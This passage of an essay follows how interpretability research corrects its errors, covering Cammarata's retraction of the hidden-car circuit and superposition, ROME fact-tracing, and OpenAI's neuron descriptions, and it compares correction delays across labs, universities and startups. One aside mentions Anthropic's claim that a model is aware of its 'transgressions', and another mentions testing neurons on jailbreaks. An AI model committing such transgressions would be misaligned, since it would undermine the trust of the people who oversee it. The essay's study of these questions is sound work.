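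They offered the same explanation for a neuron called 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these things had something in common, they generated images that would excite the neuron as much as possible. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". Neurons like this were a serious obstacle to reading circuits, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

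### What others built on it

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which Olah also co-authored, gave the hypothesis a theory. It showed that superposition can arise when small artificial networks are trained on features that are useful but rarely present. It did not show whether superposition had arisen in InceptionV1.

A year later Bricken and colleagues opened their paper on SAEs with the cat-and-car neuron and took superposition as their starting point. They also argued, though this received less attention, that a neuron can mix unrelated things without any superposition. They imagined a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the word after A with certainty, but the other three words remain equally likely after the rest, so its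 average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, there are always two equally likely words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours lumping A with B even if they are unrelated, so a network without superposition could still have neurons that nobody can make sense of.

By August 2026 the superposition hypothesis was a starting assumption at Anthropic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assumed that models use superposition and that neurons are polysemantic, and extended the idea from features to the weights between them. They suggested that some of these weights connect unrelated features and are only a side effect of superposition.

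The apparent success of SAEs probably made the superposition hypothesis look better supported than it was. Researchers trained SAEs on InceptionV1 and reported that the SAEs split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. But an SAE with enough features might split almost any neuron. If a neuron detected pointed shapes, an SAE could divide it into "cat faces" and "car fronts". Both would look cleaner than the original neuron, even though that neuron was already coherent.

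### What Cammarata took back

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis, Cammarata recalls that he and Olah found the car circuit in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car in a hiding place for later neurons to read. He now reports that no later neuron reads the car from there. He says it was the only such circuit the 2020 paper showed and "the only one I ever saw", and that to his knowledge nobody has published another.

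*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes the new reading, in which the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical things facing the camera, including many photographed dogs and cars seen from the front. These neurons then pass the signal to later neurons for cars and for dogs. Cammarata's team worked this out by following gradients through the circuit and cutting connections, with AI agents doing much of the work. The neurons had looked like dog detectors partly because the training photographs contain far more dogs than cars, so an image generated to activate them tends to turn into a dog.

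高 explains the cat-and-car neuron similarly, as a detector of V shapes, including the pointed face of a fox, a flame and the spray from a fireboat, and says that round shapes suppress it. This contradicts the 2020 paper's claim about a shared feature. It isn't obvious that V shapes explain the furry legs. People can usually find something that any two objects share, so a successful prediction is stronger evidence than a plausible story. The suppression by round shapes is some evidence of this kind, because a detector for cats and cars shouldn't respond differently to a ball than to a book. Testing the neuron on plain drawings of Vs at various angles would give better evidence, and Olah and colleagues had used that method for curves.

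This is a full concession, because Cammarata is an author of the claim and says publicly that it was wrong. Cammarata withdrew the explanation, but the observations from 2020 still hold, since the neurons do respond to both cars and dogs.

### The larger claim

Withdrawing the only known example of a hidden car doesn't show that neurons are easy to understand. For that, Cammarata needed new evidence.

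Cammarata's first piece of evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. He had found almost no neurons that made sense in the original model's last layer. He then applied later improvements in image network design, without changing the model's size or training data, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. Smaller networks seemed to use broader categories, whereas under superposition they would represent unrelated things with the same neuron.

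高 reports a more extreme test, in which the team shrank one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten were still interpretable, and one combined what had been ten curve detectors for different angles. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with sizes because, in the theory, superposition is useful when features are rare, and nearly every photograph contains curves. A late layer, where a feature might be one model of car, is a better place to look for superposition.

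The improved network shows that a messy last layer is avoidable, but because it is a different network, it can't show why the original had one. To investigate this, Cammarata retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons as they developed. He found that they began responding to things related to what they already detected, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. In his example from a language model, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

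A chain of sensible steps can lead almost anywhere. 高 gives the example of a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up covering dogs in flower fields and broccoli. A critic could fairly ask what would count as a polysemantic neuron if this one doesn't. The best way to answer is to watch neurons during training, because the explanation requires the links to appear one after another. If a neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before "diy", that would have been evidence against the explanation.

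The claim about language models rests mainly on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately and calls them poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an earlier project that he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

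These numbers come from different models and different standards, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and acknowledges that the 90% depends on judgments about how much weak activity to count and what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also responds weakly to MAGA hats. He would have preferred to give no single score, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

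The fuller evidence came on 10 November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Cammarata was one of its five authors. The paper examined another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activity at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others.

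They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. A second model, given these descriptions, could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because if a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, random text will seldom contain one. In a harder test, the second model simulated the neuron's strong activity word by word, and replacing the disabled neuron with this simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which is hard to do with a wrong description.

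The paper's claims are more cautious than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their case is strongest for high activations, which they say account for most of a neuron's influence.

### How other researchers replied

Several well-known researchers thought the essay had been oversold. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their views, as reported by MIT Technology Review. Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture, and estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that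 some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they are estimates of different things. A researcher who knows that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* still knows very little about how a model combines that neuron with thousands of others to answer a question about shipwrecks. Cammarata would say that knowing what neurons respond to makes it much easier to learn how the model combines them, but nobody has yet shown this on a large model.

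In a reply titled *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in a language model's residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in its neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, that correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. She also cites a Goodfire method that found fewer working parts in the neuron layers than there are neurons. If she is right, Cammarata is correct about neurons, but Anthropic's work on interference in the residual stream may still describe something real.

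Olah does not seem to have published a response. The closest thing to one from Anthropic is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on its alignment blog that Shone worked on as part of the company's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs seem unrelated, but it has the same effect on the output each time. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This supports much of Cammarata's claim, and it appeared on the website of the company that has invested most in the alternative. But it is the work of two researchers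 and doesn't commit Anthropic to a position.

Others questioned the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) congratulated Goodfire on the work but pointed out that safety researchers care most about unusual situations. The author asked for results on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns a model must learn on the spot. A neuron that behaves predictably on ordinary web pages may not when somebody is trying to break the model.

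The most detailed check, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), appeared on 28 November. It took as its limit the 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues had measured on one model, and found how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

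inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure depended on what it counted. Tigges and colleagues had kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts but left alone another expert that is always on. Counting that one too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brought the figure down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way text was sorted before it reached them, though this may not hold for the model Goodfire used.

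This critique's title overstates its results. The results show that larger models use more neurons at once, which makes a full explanation longer, but each of those 286,000 neurons could still have one clear function. The authors acknowledge that they have not yet tested the 90% claim and plan to do so next.

### Why it took so long

The 2020 paper appeared in March and the essay in October, more than six and a half years later. Cammarata writes that the old examples had convinced him along with much of the field, and that he changed his mind after many months of studying neurons. The long delay was in finding the error rather than admitting it, and the earlier model of conceding leaves out the time needed to find an error.

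Cammarata, plausibly, mostly blames the design of InceptionV1 and the tools of the time. The synthetic images used to rule out a shared feature in 2020 were biased towards the animals that filled the training data. Tracing one neuron's behaviour through a network took a person days, and AI agents can now do it for thousands of neurons. But researchers may not have needed 2026 technology to find the mistake about the dog neurons. The claim was that later neurons recovered the car feature from the dog neurons, and researchers in 2020 could already follow the weights to the next layer, or cut them and see what changed.

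InceptionV1 was also freely available, and Olah and colleagues had invited outsiders to join the project, so in principle an error was likely to be exposed. But a student who spent three months searching for a second hidden car and found none would have had little to publish. Reviewers could reasonably have said that the student had looked in the wrong place, or that language models were what mattered now. The lack of a second example was therefore easy to overlook, because each researcher who failed to find one could assume that somebody else had succeeded.

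By 2023 there were other reasons besides the car circuit to believe in superposition: a theory, SAEs that produced sensible features, and thousands of neurons in language models that nobody could describe. Someone who doubted the circuit could still have believed in superposition, and many presumably would have. Perhaps people left the founding example alone because it no longer seemed to matter.

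Reputations may also have protected the result. Olah's name is on the 2020 paper, the theory and the first big SAE paper, and several labs had put years of work into tools that assumed superposition. Junior researchers may well have hesitated to question it. But Potts, who was working on rival methods, and Nanda's team, which had turned away from SAEs in early 2025, had good reason to, and neither seems to have rechecked the circuit. If even critics of SAEs didn't recheck it, fear of offending the method's supporters can't be the main explanation. Ordinary trust in a famous result looks more likely.

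### What the reversal cost, and what it brought

Cammarata rejected part of one of his best-known papers, but he probably lost little by doing so. The paper had described its claims as speculative from the start, he no longer worked at OpenAI, and the research programme that grew out of the circuit was mostly other people's work. The concession also helped his new argument, because readers are more likely to believe that superposition was a misreading when one of the people who made that mistake says so.

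The essay also made him much better known, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. A short note saying only that the 2020 circuit had another explanation would have been an equally valuable correction, but hardly anyone outside the field would have heard of it. As in the group-composition dispute, the correction came with a new theory. He seems to have arrived at both together, so we can't tell from this case whether he would have published the correction without the theory.

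The claim that people can read neural networks directly is good advertising for Goodfire, and The Information reported that Cammarata's work had interested Sam Altman. Any interpretability startup would welcome Cammarata's message that the outlook is better than people feared. Readers therefore have good reason to want outside checks of the 90% figure, and Goodfire has made these easier by testing open models and putting an atlas of neurons online.

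The claim is partly against Goodfire's interests. The company had earlier described SAEs as the most successful tools of their kind, and Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with its chief executive, Eric Ho, advertised breakthrough results in resolving superposition with them. According to 高, Cammarata's team now finds that SAE features respond to a wider range of things than the original neurons do, several times wider in some comparisons. A company that still depended on selling SAE features might have found that hard to publish, but Goodfire had retired its SAE demonstration eight months before the essay and had little left to lose on SAEs. The claim could still hurt its business in another way, because if neurons really are legible, customers could use free models and cheap agents to do some of what Goodfire charges for.

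People outside Goodfire had reached some of the same conclusions. inneratom-ai credits the non-profit Transluce with showing, in November 2025, that circuits made of neurons can be small and still reflect what the model does. Shone and Dunlap had no product to sell that depended on neurons. Commercial interest may explain the confident title and the timing, but somebody could believe the claim without it.

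This case does not show that startups are better than labs at correcting old errors, or that people correct themselves once they change jobs. Cammarata might have written the same essay at OpenAI. Other researchers may have rechecked their own founding examples, found them sound and had no reason to announce it. The concession itself could be mistaken, since outsiders have mostly tested the claims about language models, not the new account of the car circuit.

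The labelling study that inneratom-ai has promised could reveal more about incentives than the essay does. The claim Cammarata gave up in October was no longer useful to him or to Goodfire. If the study shows that far fewer than 90% of poles have one main job, Cammarata and Goodfire will have to decide whether to give up a claim that is useful to them now.

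## Which settings correct errors fastest?

Anthropic took back most of what it had claimed for ghost grads after about two months, while Cammarata took back the hidden car claim after more than six and a half years. Both claims came from AI labs, so the setting alone can't explain the difference.

To compare settings, we need more cases, and for each we need to know how long it took before someone first refuted the claim publicly and how long it took its authors to concede. The first delay depends mostly on other people, while the second also depends on the authors. Two further claims, one by university researchers and one by OpenAI, are useful because both came with numbers that outsiders could test.

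### Where a model keeps a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. First the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and answers "Seattle". Then the researchers add random noise to its representation of the words "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. Finally they keep the noise but restore the original activity at one layer and one word. The importance of that piece of activity is

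P(Seattle, with noise and one piece restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in the model GPT-2 XL. Restoring one middle layer's activity at the end of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. The feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately, seemed to matter more there than attention (6.6 points restored, compared with 1.6).

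Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts at such a place. Their editing method, ROME, alters the weights of one feed-forward block so that "Space Needle" retrieves "Paris", for example. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% for reworded questions. Its accuracy on unrelated facts did not change. Ordinary retraining of a single layer did nearly as well on this test, but ROME did better on a harder one.

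*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing where a model stores a fact is little help in choosing which layer to edit. The study traced each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

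Those figures are less damning than they look, because edits scored at least 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Better evidence comes from other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and from other editing methods. Across all these combinations of edit and method, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

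Tracing is therefore a poor way to choose a layer, but much of the 2022 paper still stands. ROME does edit facts, and Hase and colleagues agree that tracing helped reveal the importance of the last word of the subject. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle layers. On this evidence, their mistake was to compare averages over many facts. Tracing and editing can both favour the middle layers on average even if tracing doesn't help to choose the layer to edit for a particular fact.

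The blog post *But is it really in Rome?* reported other limits, probably at about the same time, since it describes an October 2022 method as new. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model put the tower there only if the prompt named it. A prompt about Rome that didn't name the tower produced text about the Colosseum. The blogger accepted that ROME was never meant to rebuild a model's whole picture of the world, and raised the problems with ROME's authors, who discussed them in an interview.

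The earliest written acknowledgement of the layer result by one of the original authors seems to be a footnote in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, April 2024). Bau had been one of the two lead authors in 2022. Citing Hase's paper, they noted that traced locations are "not necessarily those which have the strongest edit performance", and gave this as a reason to try edits throughout Mamba, a different kind of language model. The concession is mild, because they accepted the finding without mentioning that it counts against the 2022 paper.

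The same paper also changed the tracing method by replacing the subject with another one (Michael Jordan with Pelé, for instance) instead of adding noise, which can push a model into states it would never reach on ordinary text. Lan and colleagues warn that such choices matter, since even measuring the answer differently can change which components look most important.

The footnote appeared 15 months after the refutation, but Meng and Bau knew about the refutation early and may have agreed with it in private. Hase and colleagues thank them both for discussing the paper's conclusions.

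### OpenAI's descriptions of neurons

In May 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote each description from passages on which the neuron had fired. Then, much as in the grading of SAE features, GPT-4 used only the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word, and the score was the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activity. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, which meant that, according to GPT-4, they accounted for most of what made the neuron fire strongly.

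Four months later, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions fitted only 50% of the phrases that made the neurons fire. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired on sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not on one about Thursday.

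OpenAI's score could miss such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five that excited the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as firing on "2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does so is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

The description is half wrong, and more than 99 times in 100 the score would give no sign of it.

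Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described neurons affected the model's answers. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activity with their activity on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The actual experiment included tasks such as converting units and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by a much simpler method, which looked for neurons that fired on the relevant words and not on others, had a far larger effect.

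The second test is less of a refutation than it appears, because OpenAI had warned at launch that its method ignored a neuron's effects on the rest of the network, that the "vast majority" of descriptions scored poorly, and that even high-scoring descriptions might fail on unusual text. The first test is fairer, but it counted any activity above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI's claim was about strong activity. A description could be right about a neuron's strongest responses and still score lower for missing the weak ones.

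It is hard to say who should have conceded the remaining errors. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) call OpenAI's interpretability team "departed but not forgotten" in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class. By January 2025 two of the team's members, Jeff Wu and William Saunders, were at Anthropic and METR, according to the author list of a review by Sharkey and colleagues. Wu, Saunders and Bau all co-wrote that review, which includes a criticism of treating hypotheses as conclusions. But its authors don't necessarily share every view in it, so co-writing it can't count as a concession about their own papers.

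### The delays compared

Times in the table are in months from the first public version of each claim. "None found" means that no public concession was found, though one may exist.

| Claim and date | Made at | First refutation | Months to refutation | Concession | Months to concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation shows what mattered to an image classifier, 2014 | University | Adebayo and colleagues (university and lab), 2018 | About 48 | None found | – |
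| Attention is not explanation, February 2019 | University | Wiegreffe and Pinter (university), by May 2019 | Under 3 | Partial, May 2019 | Under 3 |
| A network hides a car signal among its dog neurons, March 2020 | Lab (OpenAI) | None before the concession | – | Cammarata (by then at a startup), October 2026 | 79 |
| Tracing shows where to edit a fact, February 2022 | University | Hase and colleagues (university and lab), January 2023 | 11 | Sen Sharma and colleagues, April 2024 | 26 |
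| A small network multiplies matrices, February 2023 | University and non-profit | Stander and colleagues (mainly non-profit), December 2023 | 10 | None found | – |
| High-scoring descriptions capture what neurons respond to, May 2023 | Lab (OpenAI) | Huang and colleagues (university), September 2023 | 4 | Limits stated at launch, none found later | – |
| Ghost grads work much better, January 2024 | Lab (Anthropic) | Google DeepMind (lab), April 2024 | 3 | February to March 2024 | 1–2 |
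| SAEs deserve priority, April 2024 | Lab (Google DeepMind) | Heap and colleagues and others (universities), January 2025 | 9 | March 2025 | 11 |
| Under 8% of the experts' neuron activity does nearly all the work, November 2026 | Startup (Goodfire) | inneratom-ai (partial), November 2026 | Under 1 | None yet | – |

The table has no row for attention heatmaps themselves because many people used them as explanations and no single author could withdraw the idea. Some of the refutations are weaker than others, and the critics of the group-composition work, for example, were only partly right.

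There is no clear difference between labs and universities in how quickly their claims were refuted. If we rank their eight claims from fastest to slowest and put the hidden car last, the labs' claims come second, third, fourth and eighth, and the universities' come first, fifth, sixth and seventh. A random ordering would put the labs at least this far ahead 44% of the time.

Labs look better on concessions, with three out of four compared with two out of four. But the two quick ones, from Anthropic and DeepMind, appeared in informal notes about work in progress, and the slowest concession in the table also concerns a lab's claim. Jain and Wallace, at a university, revised their paper on attention about as fast as Anthropic gave up on ghost grads. They too were correcting recent work, in a preprint they could easily replace.

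Quick refutation didn't lead researchers to concede quickly. Outsiders tested OpenAI's neuron descriptions within four months, yet no later concession has turned up. DeepMind's enthusiasm for SAEs went unchallenged for longer, but DeepMind changed its mind two months after the first critical paper. The claim about where models store facts was refuted after 11 months, and the footnote followed 15 months later.

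Goodfire's single row is little evidence about startups in general. Outsiders qualified its figure within weeks, but only a few more weeks have passed since then, too few to expect a concession. Goodfire's retired SAE demonstration has no row because the company never named an error in it. The table also omits any mistakes that startups admit only to their customers, which may be the ones they correct fastest.

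### What makes correction fast?

Open weights and code clearly help researchers refute mistaken claims, but they don't give anyone a reason to try. Huang and colleagues could start from OpenAI's published descriptions and scores, and Hase's team built on code that Meng's group had released for a later editing method, according to the ecosyste.ms listing for *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. But anyone could download InceptionV1, and nobody refuted the claim about the hidden car. Researchers could also have scrambled an image classifier's weights years before Adebayo did.

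We also can't measure how much slower refutation is for closed models, because outsiders could test every claim in the table. If Anthropic is wrong that Mythos 5 is aware of its transgressions, for example, the error won't appear in a table like this one until Anthropic reports it or lets outsiders check.

A simple baseline makes a refutation more convincing once somebody thinks of it. Hase used about the simplest one possible, which was to ignore the tracing and always edit the same early-to-middle layer. Huang's team compared GPT-4's choice of neurons with a random choice, and DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes. But having a simple baseline available doesn't explain when errors get corrected, since an edge detector was available throughout the four years in which people took guided backpropagation at face value.

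The delays correlate best with whether the claim came with a measurable outcome. Ghost grads were supposed to improve training, ROME to change an answer, and GPT-4's descriptions to predict when a neuron would fire. Critics tested all three within a year. The claims about the hidden car and the saliency maps relied more on pictures that made sense to viewers, and they lasted for years. The exception is the attention dispute, which moved fast because Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objections were about what counts as an explanation, and they could make those objections in a blog post.

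This pattern may be weaker than it looks. We already knew how long each claim had lasted when we sorted them into measurable and unmeasurable ones, which may have influenced the sorting. The two claims that took longest to correct are also among the oldest, from a time when far fewer people worked on interpretability and might have checked them. The field's growth alone could have shortened later delays.

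Having another research programme to move to could make a concession easier, and DeepMind is the obvious example. OpenAI also had alternatives, moving from describing neurons to training SAEs and then to circuit sparsity. It wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* that most neurons in ordinary networks "seem to perform many distinct functions", which is a good reason to doubt short descriptions of them, but it had already raised that possibility in 2023. In *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, it admitted that it had no good way to check its interpretations of SAE features, but this wasn't about the neuron scores either. Having another programme also lets a team change the subject without conceding anything.

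Job security explains very little about how fast researchers correct errors, as far as outsiders can tell. Jain was a doctoral student when he and Wallace revised their paper within ten weeks. Bau, a professor, took longer to acknowledge Hase's result in print, and DeepMind's salaried researchers took two months to respond to the early criticism of SAEs. Nobody has published their contract terms, and a student with a supportive supervisor may feel safer than an employee whose project is under review.

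Whether the team still exists may matter more. Bau's group kept studying how models recall facts, so it had an occasion to cite Hase and something to gain from doing so. OpenAI's neuron team had scattered. Its former members could still have posted a correction, but none of them had another paper on the same method in which to include it. This is little more than a guess, since it rests on only two cases.

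### Which comparisons hold up?

Nine claims is a small sample, and it isn't random, because the table includes only claims that people noticed something wrong with. Suppose labs and universities each publish ten mistaken claims. Outsiders refute eight of the universities' claims, after a year on average. They refute only two of the labs' claims, after four months on average, because the other eight concern closed models. A table of known cases would show labs' errors being refuted three times as fast, even though eight of the labs' errors remain unrefuted.

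The same problem makes recent claims look better than old ones. A mistaken claim from 2024 can be in the table only if somebody has already found the mistake, so its delay must be far shorter than 79 months. The short delays for claims from 2023 onwards may partly reflect a field that now corrects errors faster, but we won't know until there has been time for slow corrections to appear.

Some claims are also harder to check than others. Anthropic could train more SAEs and see that ghost grads had stopped helping, whereas Stander's team had to find a second mechanism that fitted most of the evidence for the first. If labs happen to publish more easily checked claims in their informal notes, they will seem quicker to admit errors even if their researchers are no more willing to.

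Sorting people by setting is not much more reliable. The field is so small that the same few people, working for different employers, can be involved in making a claim, refuting it and conceding the error. Hase was a university doctoral student who did the work as a student researcher at Google. Cammarata helped to start OpenAI's neuron project (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) and now works at Goodfire. Saunders co-wrote the project's 2023 paper and discussed the evaluation method with Huang's team before the team published its criticism. He had also mentored the blogger who tested ROME.

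The evidence doesn't support ranking labs, universities and startups by how fast they correct errors. It does show that speed varies widely within a single setting. Concessions on labs' claims have taken anywhere from one month to 79, and finding more cases can't narrow that range. The evidence also shows a gap between refuting a claim and getting a concession. Hase and Huang made their results public and had talked to the people they were criticising, but neither result brought a prompt written concession.
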